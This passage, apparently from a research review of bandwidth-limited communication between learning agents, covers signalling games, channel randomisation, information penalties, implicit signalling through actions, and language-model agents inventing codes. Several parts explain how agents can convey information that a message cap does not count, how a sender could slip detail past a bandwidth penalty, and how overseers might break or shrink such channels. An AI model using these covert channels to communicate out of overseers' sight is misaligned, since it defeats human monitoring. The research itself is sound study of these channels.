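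|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 points | 25 points |
| 2 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 3 points | 1 point |

By the third step, the receiver had usually identified the sender's state, so sending a correction was no longer worth the penalty. The agents had learned to send extra symbols mainly when they were useful.

Controls suggest that the agents compared the echo with what they had meant to send. Agents whose echo came from a different game ignored it. Other agents received their own symbol and their partner's unlabeled and in random order, and still learned to react mainly to errors in their own symbol.

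Repetition of this kind uses extra time steps instead of longer messages. Agents that have several steps to communicate can use it to work around noise, just as the digit-game agents used extra steps to work around a limit of one bit per step.

### Scrambled symbols and strangers

Corruption can also stop agents from relying on a code they fixed in training. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, Cope and Schoots trained agents in a game that began with a short lesson. A teacher and a student saw the same three items one after another, and the teacher sent one of five symbols with each. Then the teacher alone saw one of the items and sent a final symbol, and the student had to name the item from that symbol.

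Agents trained on a clean channel succeeded every time with their training partners. With agents from other training runs, they succeeded 39 percent of the time, little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They had ignored the lesson and learned a fixed code that agents from other runs couldn't understand.

Cope and Schoots tried two remedies, in training only. The first shuffled the symbols at the start of each game, so if "a" arrived as "d" once, it did so for the whole game. Success with strangers rose to 96 percent. The students had learned to work out the code from the lesson, while the teachers could keep using the same code every time.

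The second remedy replaced individual symbols in the lesson with ones the teacher had not yet used, and rewarded both agents for sticking to the resulting code. Success with strangers peaked at 98 percent when the channel replaced 30 percent of symbols, and fell to 49 percent when it replaced all of them. Because the channel made the symbols distinct, the teachers no longer had to, and they often taught ambiguous codes on a clean channel.

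There are only 60 ways to give three items different symbols out of five, so a student could in principle have memorised every code. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, argue that this becomes impossible with many symbols and items, because the number of codes grows much faster than a network's memory. To succeed, agents would then have to learn the general skill of picking up a new code. Neither paper tests this on a larger game.

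Shuffling the symbols once per game does not reduce the channel's capacity, because different symbols still arrive as different symbols. It only removes the agents' prior agreement about what the symbols mean. An overseer could shuffle the symbols to break a secret code between two agents if their code were fixed. Agents that had practised with shuffled symbols could recover after one example of each meaning, provided they had something in view that they both recognised. Shuffling again before every symbol would prevent this recovery, but it would also make the channel useless for legitimate work, because every symbol would arrive as a random one.

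## Teams that must act under a bandwidth budget

If no message arrives in a signalling game, the receiver can only guess. A team of robots searching a building depends less on messages, because each robot can see part of the building. Messages help only if they change what a robot does. A fair test of a bandwidth limit therefore needs to score the team with a wide channel, a narrow channel, and no channel.

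### Separating the message from the agent's own state

In many designs, an agent's message is a copy of its internal state, the list of numbers it also uses to choose its actions. If a designer cuts the message to one number, the agent also has only one number to base its decisions on. The team does worse, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the narrower channel.

*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a system designed to avoid this problem. One network turns an agent's observations into an internal state. A second network condenses that state into a short message, which reaches the other agents within the same time step. Each agent then chooses its action from its own full internal state and a summary of the messages it has received. In some tasks, agents also store every message sent so far, which lets them accumulate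 information over many steps, as the receivers did in the digit game.

The group measures bandwidth by a quantity β, which caps the numbers an agent can send per step:

σ × k × d ≤ β.

Here d is how many numbers a message contains, k is how many rounds of messages agents exchange per step, and σ is the fraction of the team that each agent addresses. An agent that broadcasts 64 numbers once per step needs β = 64, and so does one that twice sends 64 numbers to half the team.

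Canesse and colleagues compared SLIM with four earlier systems on three tasks. In Predator-Prey, agents with a narrow field of view search a grid for stationary prey. In Traffic Junction, cars that cannot see each other follow fixed routes across an intersection and choose at each step whether to drive or wait. In Navigation, agents that cannot see each other steer towards separate goals. The table gives the scores at β = 64.

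| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps needed) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps needed) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

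The group then trained new teams at six lower values of β, down to 1. At β = 8, SLIM needed 5.01 steps in the easy version of Predator-Prey and 13.1 in the medium version, barely more than at β = 64. Without stored messages, the medium version took 14.3 steps. Canesse and colleagues report that SLIM's scores dropped only slightly in Traffic Junction and remained robust elsewhere, even at the tightest limits. CommFormer got much worse as the limit tightened, while CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly throughout or collapsed quickly. TarMAC also declined, except in Navigation.

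Canesse and colleagues did not test a team without messages, but *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (Weil, Ekinci and colleagues, 2023) tested such teams in a version of Traffic Junction with two lanes and up to five cars. Teams without messages avoided crashes in 30 percent of episodes, compared with 97 percent for teams that could send 128 bits per message. This version appears to match SLIM's easy one. If so, CommNet's 31.2 percent is about what a team would score without communicating.

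It is less clear whether separating the message from the internal state makes SLIM robust. TarMAC also separates them, and its performance still declined. However, TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, and the two systems differ in other ways. An experiment that removed only the separation from SLIM would settle the question, but the group did not run one.

### One number can hold many bits

SLIM limits how many real numbers agents can send per step. Computers usually store a real number in 32 bits, so even β = 1 allows about four billion different messages.

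Traffic Junction requires far fewer bits. In the two-lane version, an episode lasts 20 steps and a car moves at most one cell per step, so it can occupy at most 21 cells of its route. With two routes, there are at most 42 possible positions, and a car can report its exact position in 6 bits. One real number can hold five such reports. SLIM's good scores at β = 1 therefore don't show that the cars can coordinate with very little information.

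Networks probably can't use all 32 bits, because receivers struggle to distinguish values that are very close together. But nothing in SLIM limits how many bits they use, and Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that β ignores the precision of the numbers. DIAL's over-encoding showed that agents will pack extra information into a real number if it earns them more reward. Weil and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues suggesting that message size hardly matters when agents send real numbers but matters a great deal when they send discrete symbols. One would expect this if a few real numbers already hold most of the information the agents need.

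Counting the bits inside each message can also miss information. Weil and colleagues gave each of four agents a quarter of a handwritten digit and let it send 0, 1, 2 or 4 bits to the others. Because a message's length is also informative, each agent had 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 possible messages, or about 4.5 bits. The agents learned to use length to communicate. When the researchers replaced the content of every message with zeros, teams that chose their message lengths still did better than teams that sent meaningful content at random lengths.

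### A price on information

The information bottleneck puts a price on information itself, however many numbers carry it. Agents are trained to maximise

expected reward − λ × I(X; M),

where X is what the sender knows, M is its message, I is the mutual information between them, and λ is the price per bit. If λ is zero, the sender has no reason to leave anything out. As λ rises, it drops details that earn less reward than they cost. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, credit IMAC, a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues, with bringing this approach to learned communication between agents.

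Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so these methods charge for a quantity that is never smaller on average. For each number in a message, the sender chooses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, then sends a random value drawn from that bell curve. The charge depends on how far the curve is from a fixed one, called the prior, which is the same whatever the sender has seen. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge in bits is

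(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / (2 ln 2).

A number sent with mean μ = 0 and noise s = 1 uses no bandwidth, because it carries no information for the receiver. One with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 uses about 5.5 bits. To make a message clearer, the sender has to move the mean away from zero or reduce the noise, and beyond a certain point both changes use more bits.

In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a penalty on information helps teams cope with short messages, using agents that fought battles in the computer game StarCraft II. They first shortened the messages from 30 percent of the size of an agent's observation to 5 percent, without the penalty. Win rates fell in both designs they tried, and fell more in the one where each agent exchanged messages with only a few others. They then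 added the penalty to that design.

| Messages | Size relative to observation | Wins, mixed units | Wins, 8 marines against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Price | 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| Price | 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| Price | 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

At 5 percent, teams with the penalty won about 5 to 10 percent more often than teams without it. They also beat the team whose messages were six times as long, so learning what to keep recovered all the performance lost by shortening the messages.

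Surprisingly, though, the shortest messages did best. The communication penalty may help mainly by discouraging agents from relying on irrelevant details, which is useful at any bandwidth. The gain also depends on tuning. Across nine combinations of penalty and prior, win rates ranged from 85.6 to 92.7 percent in the first battle and from 78.3 to 88.2 percent in the second, a spread larger than the gain over the longer messages. In the design where every agent hears from every other, the penalty made no difference in the first battle and added two percentage points in the second.

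StarCraft is also a poor test of how much communication a team needs. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of their experiments because agents can win many of its battles without sending messages, just by watching what happens around them.

Duan and colleagues' method does not limit bits after training. Messages contain random noise only during training, and afterwards the sender transmits the exact mean, which could in principle carry as much detail as the computer can store. The group also tested a variant that penalized information during training but sent the exact mean even then. It won the first battle about 82 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the version trained with noise, and the second 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent.

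The sender can get around the bandwidth penalty by leaving the noise width unchanged and encoding the details in tiny differences between means. These differences add almost nothing to the penalty, and the receiver can still read them because no noise is ever added to them. Duan and colleagues explain instead that the sender can shrink the noise to nothing and put the details into the mean, but by their own formula, the penalty rises once the noise is narrower than the prior.

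Vindbjerg and colleagues studied a channel that could cut messages short. Three simulated robots mapped objects on a grid and sent each other 32 numbers per step, of which only the first few might arrive. The sender produced the numbers in order, each depending on the ones before it, and training penalised it if the team's expected reward fell when the message was cut. The team averaged a return of −0.2 with only the first eight numbers, against −0.4 with all 32. A team trained with an information penalty but no ordering averaged −6.2 with eight numbers and −7.3 with all 32.

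These averages depend heavily on occasional disastrous episodes. One baseline scored −5.4 when a tenth of each message arrived and −13.7 when three-quarters did, so bandwidth may explain little of the difference between teams.

### Limiting and pricing bits

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* combines a penalty on communication with a cap on the bits in each message. Its codebook, or numbered list of messages, has 16 entries, so each message takes 4 bits. A separate network, called a gate, controls whether an agent sends a message. Four agents used this system to search a 20 × 20 grid for targets. Making the gate stricter reduced the traffic.

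| Bits per episode | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,201 | 35.2% |
| 800 | 38.8% |
| 450 | 32.1% |
| 200 | 18.9% |
| 0 (separate baseline) | 13.8% |

Communication adds 25 percentage points to the success rate at 800 bits, 18 at 450 bits, and only 5 at 200 bits. The bit limit clearly restricts the team, although the paper does not report whether the agents retrained for each gate setting. The information penalty made a modest difference, since without it the team succeeded 35.2 percent of the time and used 950 bits.

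*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* also reports that agents which shared everything used 2,800 bits and succeeded 35.2 percent of the time. The abstract puts the saving at 41.4 percent, but going from 2,800 bits to 800 saves 71 percent. The counts for real-valued messages are doubtful too. Without the codebook, each message would presumably contain the 64 numbers the encoder produces, which take 2,048 bits at standard precision, yet the paper lists only 1,681 bits for a whole episode. The bit counts also leave out the information conveyed by silence. The agents sent bursts of messages when they found a target and almost none during routine movement, so a partner could learn something from receiving no message.

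Kapoor and colleagues, whose agents learn how precisely to speak, charge for bits without capping them. The sender rounds each number z to a multiple of a step size δ, and numbers closer to zero get shorter codes. The charge is

log2(2|z|/δ + 1) bits.

A value of zero takes no bits, while a value 3.5 steps from zero takes 3 bits. The sender can therefore use more bits where they increase reward the most. In a hard version of Predator-Prey, a system called MAGIC succeeded about 2.6 times as often with learned precision as with uniform 4-bit rounding, while sending about the same amount of data.

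The group added learned precision to five systems and tested each on six tasks, including simulated football. Traffic fell by a factor of about 9 to 180,000 compared with the original 32-bit messages. The change in success was not statistically significant in 26 of the 30 comparisons. The other four were two gains and two losses. One of the gains is suspect because the reported increase of 467 percent is above the upper limit of its own confidence interval, 428 percent. The losses were 5.8 percent for a twelvefold cut in traffic and 9.7 percent for a 7,600-fold cut.

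Savings this large mostly show how wasteful the original messages were. Many of the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a serious loss in performance. In one football task, success fell by 23 percent, with an interval from a 50 percent fall to a 6 percent rise.

In their small grid game, the speaker needs at least 1.81 bits on average to identify the goal. A moderate penalty on communication cut traffic from about 110 bits per episode to 90, and the agents still succeeded every time. A much higher penalty pushed traffic below the minimum, and success fell to about 55 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for a listener that ignores the speaker and always goes to the most common goal.

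### What a tenfold cut costs

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a team performs under a cap on bits per step. The agents search a maze for a hidden target. Each one builds a map, predicts what its partners will see next, and sends them the information most likely to correct their expectations. Agents send many of their messages from deep inside dead ends, so their partners don't have to go there. Cutting the channel from 128 bits per step to 4 lowered the team's success rate from 73.5 percent to 64.4 percent. The same cut lowered the success rate of a team that tried to broadcast everything from 67.6 percent to 28.6 percent.

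The next table puts the clearest results on a common scale, assuming that each tenfold cut has the same proportional effect. "Learned precision" here means the transformer-based system that Kapoor and colleagues tested.

| Team and task | Cut | Cost per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM, easy Predator-Prey | 64 numbers to 8 | 1% more steps |
| SLIM, medium Predator-Prey | 64 numbers to 8 | 5% more steps |
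| Learned precision, hard Traffic Junction | 180,000-fold | no measurable loss |
| Learned precision, hard Predator-Prey | 7,600-fold | 3% fewer successes |
| Predictive agents, maze | 128 bits to 4 | 8% fewer successes |
| Full broadcast, maze | 128 bits to 4 | 44% fewer successes |

For teams trained to communicate economically, cutting bandwidth tenfold seems to reduce performance by between 0 and about 8 percent. SLIM's figures are weaker evidence than the others because they count the numbers sent. The estimate holds only while the channel can still carry the information the task requires. In the search task with the codebook, going from 800 bits to 200 removed four-fifths of the benefit of communicating. The performance loss per tenfold cut is therefore small at first and then rises steeply, and a team's performance while the loss is small gives little indication of where the steep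 rise begins.

Shortening messages can even help when agents share a crowded channel. In Traffic Junction, Weil and colleagues gave the cars a channel with 512 slots, in which overlapping messages destroyed each other. Teams that sent 32-bit messages avoided crashes in 87 percent of episodes, compared with 65 percent for teams that sent 128-bit messages, because the longer messages collided more often.

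## When actions carry the message

Limits on messages restrict a team less if its members can watch each other, because an agent can also learn from what its partner does. This is called implicit communication.

Suppose a warehouse robot can pass a shelf on the left or the right, and both routes are equally short. The robot and a watching partner have agreed that left means the loading bay is free and right means it is full. The robot's choice then gives the partner one bit of information without lengthening the trip. Passing ten such shelves gives the partner ten bits, even though a log of the team's messages would be empty.

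If the route to the right takes two steps longer, signalling lengthens the average trip. When the bay is full half the time, the choice of route carries one bit and adds one step on average. When the bay is full one time in ten, the choice carries 0.47 bits and adds only 0.2 steps. Sending less information therefore takes fewer extra steps per bit, about 0.43 instead of 1.

### How much a move can reveal

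Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, worked out this trade-off for any Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s′|s, x) that gives the probability that action x in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, x) for taking action x in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

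The partner sees the states but not the actions. The action X is then the input to a channel, and the next state S′ is its output. With S as the current state, the capacity in bits per step is

C = max I(X; S′ | S) = max [H(S′|S) − H(S′|S, X)],

where the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing actions at random in each state.

The formula is conditional on S because the partner has already seen the current state, which makes it side information and not part of the message. The partner also needs to know the current state to interpret the next one, since a robot beside a wall may stay put whether it tries to move or not. The first term measures how unpredictable the next state is to someone who knows only the current one. Subtracting the second removes the part caused by chance events in the environment.

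One of the paper's examples is a wheel with three regions, worth 5, −5 and 0 points. At each step, the agent spins the wheel clockwise or anticlockwise. The pointer moves to the next region in that direction 80 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. The partner learns which direction the agent chose only if the pointer moves. An agent that picks directions at random can convey up to 0.8 bits per spin, but it averages zero points. The highest-scoring policy moves back and forth between the 5 and the 0 and averages 2.5 points, but it conveys nothing because the partner can predict every choice.

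Applying the formula to this game gives the points in between:

| Average reward per spin | Reward given up | Capacity, bits per spin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | none | 0 |
| 2.25 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.35 |
| 1.25 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 |

Agents that give up the first tenth of the reward gain more than a quarter of the capacity, but giving up the second half adds only a fifth. Wu and colleagues prove that the capacity gained per unit of reward never increases as agents give up more. Agents can always divide their time between two policies, so they can do at least as well as a straight line between any two points on the trade-off curve.

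*Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gündüz, 2025) reports a similar curve for a controller that keeps a quantity near zero despite random disturbances. If the best controller's average cost is J* and the agents tolerate an extra cost of V, the capacity is ½ log2(1 + V/J*) bits per step, provided that the cost does not include control effort. The capacity is about 0.07 bits per step if the agents accept a 10 percent higher cost, and half a bit if they accept twice the cost. When the cost also includes control effort, the same extra cost gives a lower capacity.

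### What trained agents achieved

These formulas give the most any code could convey. Wu and colleagues also trained neural networks to find codes and measured how much reward the agents gave up.

In one task, an agent moves a board along the bottom of a 3×3 grid to catch falling balls, earning 5 points for each catch and losing 5 for each miss. An agent that only catches balls averages 1.66 points per step. When the board always moved as intended, the trained agent could send one bit every five steps without errors and still average 1.5 points per step. With an allowed error rate of one bit in 10,000, it averaged 1.6.

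Even this small loss was avoidable in principle. A ball takes three steps to fall, and the board never needs more than two moves to get under it, so the agent always has at least one spare move per ball. That move can carry one bit, and one bit every three steps is more than the trained agent sent. The loss may come from the training method, which penalised the agent for departing from a chosen policy even when the departure did not affect the catch.

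Sending messages through actions reduced the reward more in a harder task, where a robot collected goods on a 4×4 grid and 20 percent of its movements led to an unintended extra step. Sending one bit every five steps without errors lowered its average reward from 0.753 to 0.45.

In another test on the wheel, the agents communicated with almost no loss of reward. They had to imitate a policy that already chose the less likely direction 30 percent of the time, and at one bit every five spins they got about 3 bits in 1,000 wrong. Communicating lowered the reward so little because the policy's randomness had already lowered it, and the table implies that any policy this random earns less than half of the best possible reward.

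### Matching messages to a policy's randomness

Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) built a method around this idea in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*. In their game, a sender receives a message, then carries out an unrelated task. A receiver sees the full record of the sender's states and actions and guesses the message. The agents share the reward from the task, plus a bonus if the guess is right.

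The paper's smallest example shows why ordinary trial and error can fail. The sender has two equally likely messages and three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0 points. If it always takes the 4-point action, the receiver can only guess the message, and the agents average 4 points plus half the bonus. If it takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, they average 3.5 points plus the whole bonus. This second strategy is a code, and it scores higher whenever the bonus exceeds one point. But a sender that learns the task first will always take the 4-point action, and the agents can then get stuck without a code, as Skyrms's players could.

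Sokota and colleagues avoid this by separating the task from the code. They first train a policy to maximise

expected reward + α × entropy of its actions,

so that it chooses at random among good actions. A higher α makes it more random, at the expense of reward. Both agents know this policy. The sender then lets its message settle choices that the policy would have left to chance. If the policy would go left or right with equal probability, half of the remaining messages can correspond to left and half to right, and the receiver can rule out half of them after seeing the move. If the policy goes left three times in four, the choice can carry at most 0.81 bits. If it always goes left, the choice carries none.

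The paper proves that, averaged over all messages, the sender takes each action exactly as often as the original policy would. The expected reward from the task is therefore the same.

The guarantee covers only the average over messages. Suppose the original policy in the small example picks the 4-point and 3-point actions equally often. Both it and the sender average 3.5 points, but sending one message always earns 4 and sending the other always earns 3. The guarantee also compares the sender with the original policy, not with the best possible one, which would earn 4 points every time. As on the wheel, the choice of a random policy may hide some of the reward lost by communicating.

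The first experiment used a 4×4 grid, where the sender had to get from one corner to the opposite one within eight moves. With 8 or 32 possible messages, the new method and a standard reinforcement-learning sender both did almost perfectly. With 128 messages, the standard sender got its message across only slightly more than half the time, although its receiver always made the best possible guess. The new method stayed at or near the optimum.

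The grid limits how much any method can convey. There are only 20 shortest routes between the corners, each six moves long, so a sender restricted to them could convey at most log2(20), or about 4.3 bits. The two spare moves raise the number of routes to at least 316, or 8.3 bits, which is more than the 7 bits needed to choose among 128 messages. A deadline of six moves would have ruled out most of the messages, even though it doesn't look like a restriction on communication.

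The other experiments used far more messages. They were run in Cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole, and in the video game Pong. The senders had to convey black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels (256 bits) in Cartpole and 22×22 pixels (484 bits) in Pong. With suitable values of α, the receiver recovered every pixel while the sender achieved the maximum score.

Sokota and colleagues then had the game sometimes replace the sender's action with a random one. The Cartpole sender kept the pole balanced, but the image picked up errors, which were barely visible when 5 percent of actions were random. The Pong sender still conveyed a perfect image at that level but won only about 80 percent of its games. When half the actions were random, the senders could neither play well nor convey a clear image.

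*Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) extended the guarantee from the average over messages to each single message, provided that sender and receiver share a source of random numbers. Chen and Gündüz propose using the method to mark a policy with its owner's identity, which an observer could recover from the policy's behaviour. In their tests, observers who saw only the states recovered the mark almost every time after about 40 to 50 steps. The observers did better when the policy was more random and worse when the environment was more random.

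### Pursuit without a message channel

In all these experiments, researchers either gave the sender a message and rewarded the agents for conveying it, or designed a code for them. Agents can also start responding to each other's movements when they are rewarded only for the task.

In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) trained simulated predators to catch a single prey that always headed for the widest gap between them. The predators had no message channel, but each could see every other agent's position. They were faster than the prey at the start of training, but their speed gradually fell to 60 percent of the prey's, which made chasing it in a straight line useless.

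The trained predators caught fast prey more often than predators following a hand-written "pincer" strategy to surround the prey. They also did better than a trained team whose members could not see each other. As they closed in, they seemed to adjust their positions to their teammates' movements, and sometimes backed away from the prey to keep the formation intact. The paper describes the evidence for this coordination as only qualitative.

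The following year, the same researchers tried to measure the effect in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2021). They trained teams of three predators that could catch prey moving at twice their speed. The pincer strategy and the team whose members could not see each other failed once the predators were 20 percent slower than the prey. To estimate how much the predators influenced each other, they calculated the mutual information between one predator's move and a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies.

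Some of those bits may not have passed between the predators. Two predators chasing the same prey will often turn at the same time because the prey turned. The measure even rose slightly for predators that ran straight at the prey and ignored their teammates, an effect the paper calls "phantom coordination". The predators also had no private information to share, since each saw the whole scene. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that the team invented a code, though they are good evidence that a team can coordinate without messages.

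The predators that could not see each other instead coordinated by each learning a fixed role, such as always approaching from the left, much as Lewis's campers each went in their own direction without discussion. This needed no communication, but it left the predators unable to adapt to what their teammates were doing.

### A cap that covers only messages

If a cap limits an agent's messages to k bits per step, and its partner can learn c bits per step from its actions, the agent can convey up to k + c bits per step. The cap does not affect c. For example, an agent that always has four equally good moves can convey 2 bits per step through its choice of move, provided its partner sees which one it makes. Over 50 steps, that adds up to 100 bits, even if k is zero.

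*The Control Plant as a Communication Channel* considers an extreme case of this kind.

In the 2026 paper, two agents with no message channel between them steer a system together towards a target that only the leader knows. The leader signals the target through its effect on the system, and the follower infers the target by watching. The leader has to depart from the controls it would otherwise choose, but the total cost is close to what the agents could achieve with explicit messages, so an overseer would have gained almost nothing by banning messages.

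Agents can also communicate through their actions when an overseer limits their messages. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and the rules let them communicate only by giving hints about colours and numbers. A team of two can give at most 29 hints in a game, according to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). But every player sees every action, and can infer information from a teammate's choice of one action over another.

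Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, gave their agents a shared table that assigned each hint a second meaning, in addition to its information about the cards. The agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25, compared with 23.81 for the best previous learning method. The result is less impressive as learning because the agents didn't have to invent the table, but it is just as relevant to a cap, since agents could get a code from a designer or from earlier practice. In one version of the method, agents first learn what to tell each other over a direct message channel and then switch to conveying it through actions, so removing the channel after training would not erase what they had learned to communicate.

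Without an agreed or learned code, a partner may see every move and still not know what it means. The receivers in Sokota and colleagues' games needed to know the sender's policy, and a stranger watching the warehouse robot would see only a robot going around a shelf. The partner also has to see the actions or their effects, which chance events can obscure, as happened on the wheel.

An overseer could therefore reduce c by restricting what agents see of each other, by adding randomness to the effects of their actions, or by allowing them fewer ways to do the task. Each of these can interfere with legitimate work. The predators that could not see their teammates failed against fast prey, and unreliable controls made the Pong player lose a fifth of its games. Requiring the warehouse robot always to pass shelves on the left would do no harm while both routes are clear, but the robot would get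 stuck if the left one were blocked.

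## Language-model agents inventing a code

Neural networks that learn to signal from scratch usually need thousands of rounds of training. Language models can instead read a record of earlier rounds and reason about what each message meant. How well this works depends on what the agents can remember and how much they can send, and Talebirad and colleagues varied both.

The sender and receiver were both GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and each pair played 200 rounds. In every round, both agents saw the same four of the eight objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender chose a message of two or three symbols, the receiver guessed, and both then learned the answer. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

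Every agent could see a list of the last 20 rounds, with the message, the target and whether the guess was right. Some pairs had only this list, while in others each agent also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote every round. The table gives the receiver's success rate over the last 50 rounds, averaged across runs where there was more than one.

| Possible messages | Symbols per message | Runs of each kind | Window only | Window and notebook |
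|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 48% | 54% |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 54% | 68% |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 72% | 76% |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 66% | 65% |
| 64 | 3 | 3 | 58% | 76% |
| 125 | 3 | 1 | 68% | 90% |

With eight messages, one for each object, both kinds of agents averaged 54.2 percent. The runs fell into two groups, one scoring 66 percent or more and the other 56 percent or less. With 25 messages, the notebook agents averaged 86.7 percent and the other agents 74.7 percent. With 64 messages, they averaged 76.0 and 58.0 percent, respectively.

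### Why early mistakes last

Two objects collide when the sender uses the same message for both. Suppose two of eight objects collide early in a game and the other six have their own messages, so seven messages are in use. To fix the collision, the sender has to move one of the two objects to an unused message. If there are eight messages, only one is unused, and any other choice creates a new collision. A sender that picked a replacement at random would find the unused message one time in seven. With 25 messages, it would find an unused one three times in four, because 18 of the other 24 are unused.

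Talebirad and colleagues report that with eight messages, collisions from the first few rounds usually lasted for the rest of the game. Trained networks also needed about two or three bits of spare capacity to find a code. The notebook agents did well with about 1.64 spare bits (log2(25/8)).

Collisions explain only part of the low scores. The receiver sees the candidates, so a shared message causes trouble only when more than one of its objects is present. A single collision in an otherwise perfect code lowers the success rate only to 95 percent. In the notebook runs with eight messages, about five of the eight objects shared their most common message with another object. If a sender stuck to such a code, the receiver could succeed between 62 and 80 percent of the time, depending on how the objects were grouped. The agents averaged 54 percent, so the senders probably also used their codes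 inconsistently. The notebooks support this, since some senders kept giving old messages new meanings, which made what the receiver had learned useless.

Message length may also have played a part. The eight-message channel used three symbols per message, and agents did worse with three symbols than with two at similar capacity. Notebook agents scored 65 percent with 27 three-symbol messages and 87 percent with 25 two-symbol messages. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that every extra position is one more thing to agree on. Most agents kept a list of whole messages instead of giving each feature its own position, so they didn't benefit from having three positions for objects with three features, and longer messages just gave them more to keep track of.

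Going from eight messages to nine also shortened each message from three symbols to two, so it is hard to say how much a single spare message helps.

### Memory as a limit

Agents without a notebook did worse with 64 messages than with 25, although with three runs each, the difference could be due to chance. Talebirad and colleagues tested whether a 20-round window was too short for the agents to keep track of so many messages. With windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, the agents scored 50, 34, 52 and 52 percent. Agents with a notebook reached 94 percent with a window of only ten rounds.

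The agents had plenty of examples. Each object is the target in one round out of eight on average, so a given object is missing from about 7 percent of 20-round windows and only 0.5 percent of 40-round windows. It seems more likely that the examples contradicted each other. A sender with 64 messages can easily use several of them for the same object, and a longer list then contains more contradictions. An agent with a notebook can settle on one meaning for each message and keep it after the rounds that established it have left the window.

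With 25 messages, agents without a notebook scored 46 percent when the window was five rounds long and 80 percent when it was 20. They scored 70 percent with a window of 40 rounds, but each figure comes from 50 rounds of one run, so a ten-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

The type of memory mattered too. With 27 messages, a private notebook gave no advantage. Agents that kept a list of ten entries and could edit only one per round did worse, at 53 percent, because outdated entries piled up. Pairs that could read a public table of which messages had worked scored best, at 83 percent. This table is side information because it gives both agents the same list of meanings without using the channel.

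All these results come from one model, and half of the channels had only one run of each kind. The evidence that memory matters is stronger than the evidence for how many messages a pair of language models needs.

### The two-bit code the agents missed

As the earlier example with these eight objects showed, log2(4) = 2 bits are enough when both agents see the same four candidates, because the sender can signal the target's position among them in an agreed order. The agents could have used the order in which both their instructions listed the eight objects. Suppose the candidates, in that order, are the large red circle, the small red square, the small blue circle and the large blue square. The sender calls them AA, AB, BA and BB, so it sends BA if the target is the small blue circle. In another round, the small blue circle might come first among the candidates, and the sender would call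 it AA.

The number of bits needed depends only on how many candidates there are. If the agents had agreed on an order for a million objects and saw four of them, two bits would still be enough.

With four messages, the channel carried exactly two bits. The next table compares the agents' scores with those of three codes, each used without mistakes.

| Code or agents | Success with at most four messages |
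|---|---|
| Colour only | 49% |
| Colour and shape | 79% |
| Rank among the candidates | 100% |
| Agents with a window only | 48% |
| Agents with a notebook | 54% |

The agents scored about as well as they would have if the sender had reliably told the receiver only the target's colour. They neither found the rank code nor made good use of a much simpler one.

The set-up discouraged the rank code. The instructions required the sender to use the same message for the same object and different messages for different objects. With eight objects and four messages, the sender could not do both. The record of earlier rounds also left out the candidates, so a receiver reading it would have seen AA stand for many different objects, with no sign that each had come first among the candidates in its round. In practice, both agents would have had to think of the rank code independently.

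The agents did make some use of the candidates. In one run with 25 messages, the sender wrote in its notebook, "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." Size is needed only if two candidates share a colour and shape, so this sender was taking into account what the receiver could see. The pair succeeded 88 percent of the time.

### Would stronger models find it?

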